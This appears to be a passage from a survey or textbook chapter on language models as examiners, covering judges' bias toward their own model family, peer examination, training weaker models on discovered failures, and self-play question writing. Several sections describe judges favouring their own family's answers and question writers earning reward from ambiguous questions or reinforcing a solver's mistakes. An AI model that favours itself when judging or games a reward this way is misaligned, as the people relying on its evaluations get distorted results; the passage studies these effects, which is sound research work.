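Xu, Agrawal and colleagues measured the two kinds of bias separately. To measure bias in the questions, they had each of the three models write texts to translate, and an independent program scored the translations. To measure bias in the marking, they had each model judge translations of texts that people had written. The table shows how many places higher (out of three) a model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests, and by its own judgement than by theirs. A negative number means that it ranked lower.

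| Direction of translation | Source of bias | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, from languages with few written resources | Questions | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| | Marking | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| From English into those languages | Questions | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| | Marking | 0.11 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Marking the answers caused more bias than writing the questions, and both effects were small when the original texts were in English, which all three models write well. The larger figures probably overstate the bias, because each model's rivals also favour themselves, which pushes that model down. If three equally good models all favoured themselves to the same degree, this measure would be one and a half times the true bias.

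Testing in English doesn't fully prevent examiner bias. In another test with open-ended requests, where each model both wrote the requests and judged the responses, GPT-4.1's bias was about 0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba. But the three models all ranked three weaker open models in the same order, which is reassuring for cases where the examiner is much stronger than the models it tests.

### Judges that prefer their own family

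*Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a judge that gives its own model family high marks may be right that those answers are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a way to distinguish this from favoritism. They had judges from four open model families compare pairs of responses. No judge saw its own responses, but some of the responses came from another model in its family.

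All four judges favoured responses from their own model family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 62.0% of the available points, while the other three judges gave them an average of 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's responses 49.7%, compared with an average of 42.1% from the other three. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by about 7.6 points, although their own scores alone would suggest a strong bias for Qwen and none for Yi. The preference was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for quality, including with human verdicts on some of the pairs, didn't reduce the preference.

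Familiar wording may explain part of this preference. Text from their own model family was more predictable to the judges, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%. However, the judges were older models and unreliable, picking a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the two responses swapped places.

Results from other judges are mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test that uses leading models as judges, found that the judges did not strongly prefer models from their own families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text, and found that every one favoured its own output. Models based on Qwen also showed some preference for each other's output. The risk of bias is greatest when the judge has to decide what makes a good answer. If it only has to compare a number with the answer key,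 style should matter much less.

### Taking turns as examiner

Bai and colleagues proposed peer examination as a remedy. Several models take turns questioning and marking the others, and a vote combines the results. They tried this with ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude Instant, Google's Bard and Vicuna-13B. Each model wrote 100 questions across 20 domains. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks.

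| Examiner | Claude's answers | ChatGPT's answers | Bard's answers | Vicuna's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | – | 41 | 41 | 42 |
| ChatGPT | 98 | – | 99 | 98 |
| Bard | 100 | 100 | – | 99 |
| Vicuna | 96 | 95 | 92 | – |
| Plain average | 98.0 | 78.6 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| Adjusted average | 99.7 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

Claude has a large lead in the plain average because it gave full marks far less often than the other examiners and was the only model that Claude didn't examine. The adjusted average corrects for this by setting the highest score from each examiner to 100. All four models then finish within two points of one another, which is too close for a reliable ranking with so few questions.

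Bai and colleagues rank the models in the order Claude, ChatGPT, Bard, Vicuna, and note that this matches a popular leaderboard based on human votes. But Vicuna comes second in both averages, so their ranking presumably relies on the pairwise comparisons they also ran. The marks also don't show whether Claude asked harder questions or marked more strictly, because each examiner both wrote the questions and marked the answers. Having the other models mark the answers to Claude's questions would settle that.

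Voting did help with preferences for style. GPT-4 tended to prefer Vicuna's answers after ChatGPT reworded them, but Claude and Bard had different preferences, and combining the verdicts gave a more balanced result. The choice of judges still matters. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's members altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across model families.

Yuan and colleagues tested a similar remedy for the questions. Their models reworded one another's questions and helped correct the answer keys, but this reduced self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the tests lowered it much further, to 0.031 with three models and 0.008 with seven. Much of this drop occurs because a model that wrote a third of the questions has an advantage on only that third. The full system, which also gives less weight to tests that disagree with the rest, uses about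 30% more tokens. Across all the tasks and methods they tried, it raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833.

Full peer examination can take far more computation. If n models each write m questions for all the others, they produce n(n − 1)m answers. With 100 questions each, that is 1,200 answers for four models and 9,000 for ten. If every model except the one answering votes on each answer, ten models also give 81,000 verdicts.

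Voting works less well when the examiners share mistakes. If three judges each err on 10% of answers independently, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If each judge still errs on 10% but all three make the same mistake on 5% of answers, with their other errors independent, the majority is wrong on nearly 6%. For testing a few weaker models, one strong examiner with answer keys from outside sources, plus a second judge from another model family, is probably a better use of resources. Peer examination makes more sense for ranking models of similar strength, but people still have to suggest subjects that all the models' questions would miss.

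## Training the weaker model on its failures

Questions that are unfair for ranking models can still help improve the model that failed them. Training on the failures also tests whether the examiner found real gaps. If a model is weak at geometry, training it on a hundred geometry examples should raise its overall mathematics score more than training it on a hundred examples from random areas. If the apparent weakness came only from bad luck or wrong answer keys, the geometry examples should help about as much as the random ones.

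The quantity to look at is

benefit of targeting = gain from targeted examples − gain from the same number of other examples

Suppose a model's mathematics score rises from 50% to 54% after geometry practice and from 50% to 52% after general practice. Targeting geometry added 2 points. General practice would have produced the other 2, so they can't be credited to the examiner. The test has to cover all of mathematics, because geometry practice would improve a geometry score even for a model with no special weakness in geometry.

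### Training on a thousand failures

In AutoDetect, Cheng and colleagues trained the target model to reproduce GPT-4's reference answers on about 1,000 examples from the search. They adjusted only a small set of added parameters, because training the whole model on so little data harmed it. The table shows scores on IFEval, which tests whether models obey checkable instructions, and on three other human-written test sets, before and after training.

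| Target model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.3 → 42.5 | 18.9 → 25.9 | 2.5 → 4.7 | 13.4 → 18.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.2 → 51.8 | 51.9 → 65.0 | 6.5 → 12.6 | 31.7 → 36.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.2 → 54.3 | 42.9 → 54.8 | 4.5 → 12.6 | 32.9 → 40.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.1 → 72.6 | 75.4 → 79.9 | 23.9 → 27.1 | 55.5 → 61.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.9 → 79.1 | 92.2 → 92.4 | 42.3 → 46.9 | 79.3 → 81.1 |

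Every score rose, but Llama 3 70B gained only about three problems on GSM8K and three on HumanEval. It had little room to improve on GSM8K, but that can't explain its small gain on IFEval. A strong model has fewer gaps for the examiner to find and less to learn from GPT-4.

That second possibility could apply to every result in the table. A weaker model trained on a stronger model's answers may improve whatever the questions are about. It may learn to work step by step, or just to present results more clearly. The gains alone therefore don't show that the examiner found the right weaknesses.

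### Is the model only copying better answers?

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on questions from other sources, using the same training settings. Self-Instruct has a language model write varied new tasks without using the target model's failures. OPRO and PAIR search for failures but tend to find the same ones repeatedly.

| Source of the questions | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
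| No training | 32.3 | 18.9 | 2.5 | 13.4 |
| Self-Instruct | 35.7 | 21.5 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| OPRO | 34.8 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| PAIR | 37.2 | 24.6 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| AutoDetect | 42.5 | 25.9 | 4.7 | 18.7 |

Training on the untargeted questions produced about a third of AutoDetect's gain on IFEval and GSM8K. If GPT-4 answered those questions too, that third is roughly what the weaker model gains from GPT-4's answers in general, and something else must explain the rest.

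AutoDetect's questions were harder than Self-Instruct's, but difficulty can't fully explain why training on them helped more. In mathematics, Llama 2 7B failed 93.2% of OPRO's questions and 96.1% of AutoDetect's follow-ups, yet training on OPRO's questions helped much less on GSM8K. Variety seems to matter as well. AutoDetect's lead over PAIR on GSM8K is small enough to be due to chance.

A more direct control used the questions that AutoDetect had found for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They came from the same search method but helped Llama 2 7B less than the questions found for Llama itself. This is good evidence for targeting. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo is the stronger model, so the questions it fails are probably harder, and a small model may learn little from them. Failures found for a model of similar strength, such as Mistral 7B, would have made a cleaner comparison.

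Copying answers has a cost too. GPT-4's reference answers weren't all correct, and perhaps one example in eight taught the model something wrong.

### Does the weakness go away?

Cheng and colleagues also repeated the cycle of testing and training with Llama 2 13B. Its IFEval score rose from 34.3% to 43.3% in the first round, then to 45.4% in the second and 47.1% in the third. Most of the improvement came in the first round, which would fit either explanation, since the model may have closed its largest gaps first or learned GPT-4's general habits first.

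When the model was examined again after training, its failure rate had fallen from 50.2% to 43.4%. The rate fell much further in some categories, from 64.4% to 32.2% for writing in an imagined situation and from 78.9% to 58.9% for tasks in several languages. Failure rates in the five listed categories fell by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 7 overall, so the remaining categories must have improved much less or become worse. The starting rate also doesn't match the 39.7% from the main experiment, so the two examinations may differ in more than the training.

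The failure rate may fall only modestly even when the training works, because an adaptive search shifts to the model's remaining weaknesses as old ones disappear. To find out whether a particular weakness is gone, the examiner has to test for it again.

### The same answers with different guidance

Zeng and colleagues controlled for copying more carefully. They had GPT-4o mini write 128 training questions. In one condition, its instructions described mathematics in general. In the other, each question had to target one of nine weaknesses that EvalTree had found in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini also wrote the answers in both conditions, and the researchers measured the result on a separate part of the MATH test set.

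With EvalTree's guidance, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, which was 2.5 times the gain from general guidance. General guidance must therefore have added about 1.5 points, and targeting added about 2.2 more, with roughly 14 examples per weakness. GPT-4o mini's answers helped Llama in both conditions, so they can't explain the difference between them.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment on DS-1000, a set of data science problems in Python, with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.9% with EvalTree's guidance. On both test sets, EvalTree's descriptions also led to better results than descriptions from TextDiff and QualEval, the two rival methods for describing weaknesses.

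How the system groups the questions can matter a lot, though a user might not think about this choice. When the researchers built the tree with a different clustering method, the result on MATH was about the same (52.9%), but accuracy on DS-1000 reached only 33.4%, which eliminated nearly half the gain there.

The skills on which Llama scores badly are probably hard for most models, and practice on hard skills may help any model more than general practice does. This could also explain Llama's gains. Training Llama on another model's weaknesses, as Cheng and colleagues did, would test this explanation. Reporting the gains on the nine weak skills separately would also help, since the overall score doesn't show which skills improved.

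### Learning without answers to copy

Huang and colleagues trained the target model with reinforcement learning, without using the stronger model's answers. They used questions from ProbeLLM and mixed in some that the target model had already answered correctly, to keep it from forgetting what it could do. The model attempted each question eight times, and GPT-5.2 gave each attempt 1 point if it matched the answer key and 0 if it didn't.

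Their training method, GRPO, compares the attempts at one question with each other. In its standard form,

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can therefore make a model more reliable at something it sometimes gets right, but it cannot directly supply a fact the model never produces.

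Both models that Huang and colleagues trained scored higher on failure-prone questions as the training set grew to 150 or 200 examples. Beyond that, the gains shrank, and scores dropped slightly with the largest sets. The researchers suspect that too many similar failures taught the models narrow patterns. Scores on ordinary test questions stayed about the same.

The models never saw the stronger model's reasoning, so copying it can't explain these gains. However, they weren't compared with models trained on the same number of untargeted questions, so the benefit of targeting is unknown. The test questions also came from ProbeLLM's own searches, which often produce many variations of a single question. Unless all the variations of a question are kept together in either the training set or the test set, the model may train on near-copies of test questions.

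Faulty answer keys are another risk. If the examiner repeatedly misreads a convention, training rewards the target model for the same misreading, which raises its score on the examiner's questions while lowering its real accuracy.

### Training a model to ask

*Ask-E* reverses the roles by training a model to write questions and then testing whether it has become better at answering them. The trained model is Qwen3.5-4B. In each session it probes two solvers for three rounds and writes a final question, which earns

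- 1.0 if exactly one solver is right
- 0.2 if both are right
- −0.2 if neither is right

The penalty is meant to deter unclear questions, which both solvers tend to fail. It also makes the examiner less likely to risk harder questions. Suppose the examiner can write an easy question that both solvers will certainly answer, for a reward of 0.2, or a harder one that separates them with probability p and that both otherwise fail. The harder question has an expected reward of p − 0.2(1 − p), which exceeds 0.2 only if p is above one third. A bonus for questions unlike recent ones discourages repetition. The bonus is multiplied by the main reward, so strange questions that both solvers fail earn nothing extra.

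Qwen has no stronger model to copy from during training, because all 12 solvers are at or below its level and Qwen supplies the answer key. After 200 training steps, Qwen separated the solvers more often, but its accuracy on competition problems changed much less. The table gives its average accuracy over eight tries per problem, with the results after training also averaged over three training runs.

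| Test | Problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 30 | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.9% | 44.9% |

*Ask-E* reports a pooled gain of 1.1 points over all 550 problems, with gains of 0.7 to 1.4 across three runs. Those figures match an average of the four tests that gives a test of 30 problems as much weight as one of 400. If every problem is weighted equally, the average gain is 0.8 points and the smallest gain in the three runs is 0.1.

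These results are too weak to establish that the effect is real, although the paper takes the improvement in all three runs as a sign that it is. All three runs are compared with the same measurement of the untrained model, whose standard error could be as high as 0.75 points. If that measurement came out low by chance, every run would seem to improve. A small effect is still plausible, because Qwen has to draft a solution to each question it writes, which gives it practice in solving problems.

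### Question writers and solvers that train together

In self-play, one model writes questions, another answers them, and both learn from the results. The two are often copies of the same model. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the question writer for questions at the edge of the solver's ability. If the solver succeeds in a share p of its attempts, a simple reward of this kind for the writer is

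reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

The question writer's reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and 0 when it always or never succeeds. As the solver improves, old questions become easy and earn a lower reward, so the writer has to find harder ones. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses this to train a model that answers questions with a search engine. It starts the writer and the solver from the same model and uses no human-written questions.

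What the solver can learn depends largely on where the answer key comes from. R-Zero uses the solver's own most common answer as the key, so if the solver usually makes the same mistake, training rewards that mistake and makes it more frequent. The solver then looks more accurate because its answers agree more often, but the gap is harder to close. Ambiguous questions also cause problems. If the solver switches between two reasonable readings of a question, its success rate is about 0.5, and the question writer gets nearly the full reward even though the solver can't learn anything from the question.

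*SPICE* (2025) brings in outside information from web documents. A single model writes and answers the questions, but it sees the document only while writing. AutoBencher uses privileged information in the same way. Training can then use the document to correct the solver when most of its attempts are wrong. The questions can still have the usual faults of those written from documents.

The writer doesn't have to be trained at all. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, leave it unchanged and select among its questions instead. The method aims to draw a question x with

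probability proportional to p₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Here p₀(x) is the probability that the unchanged writer produces question x, r(x) is a score based on the solver's performance, and β sets how strongly the score counts. With β = 0.5, a question that scores 1 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0 and has the same p₀. The system approximates this distribution by repeatedly altering questions and deciding whether to keep each new version.

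Deng and colleagues report reasoning results competitive with R-Zero's in less than half the training time. If the model writing the questions stays unchanged, it can't learn tricks for earning rewards, but the selection can still favour ambiguous questions that score well.

Self-play can improve a solver without producing a usable record of its weaknesses. The solver changes throughout, so a question that exposed a gap in the first round may be easy by the third, and success rates from different rounds aren't comparable. Measuring what the training repaired requires a fixed set of questions that neither the question writer nor the solver uses in training.

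### Keeping questions back for the next test

Once a model has trained on a question, a correct answer no longer shows that the gap has closed, because the model may have memorised the answer. Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions about some weakness right. After training on half of them, it scores 95% on that half and 60% on the half it never saw. The training improved the model on that weakness by 20 points, the gain on the unseen half, rather than by the 55 points it gained on the questions it trained on.

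The split between training and test questions has to come before training, and it should keep variations of one question in the same set. For the model that turned a cup of water into 16 teaspoons, a minimal test would change the names and numbers in the question. A better test would use other quantities that invite a needless conversion. It would also include ratio problems the model already handled well, to check that training hasn't made it worse at them.

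New questions written to test the description of a weakness can also test whether training fixed it. Both the trained model and the original should answer them, since the new questions may be easier than the old ones. If the original model fails them and the trained one doesn't, the description was right and the training worked. Those questions can then be used for another round of training, after which the examiner will need to write new ones.
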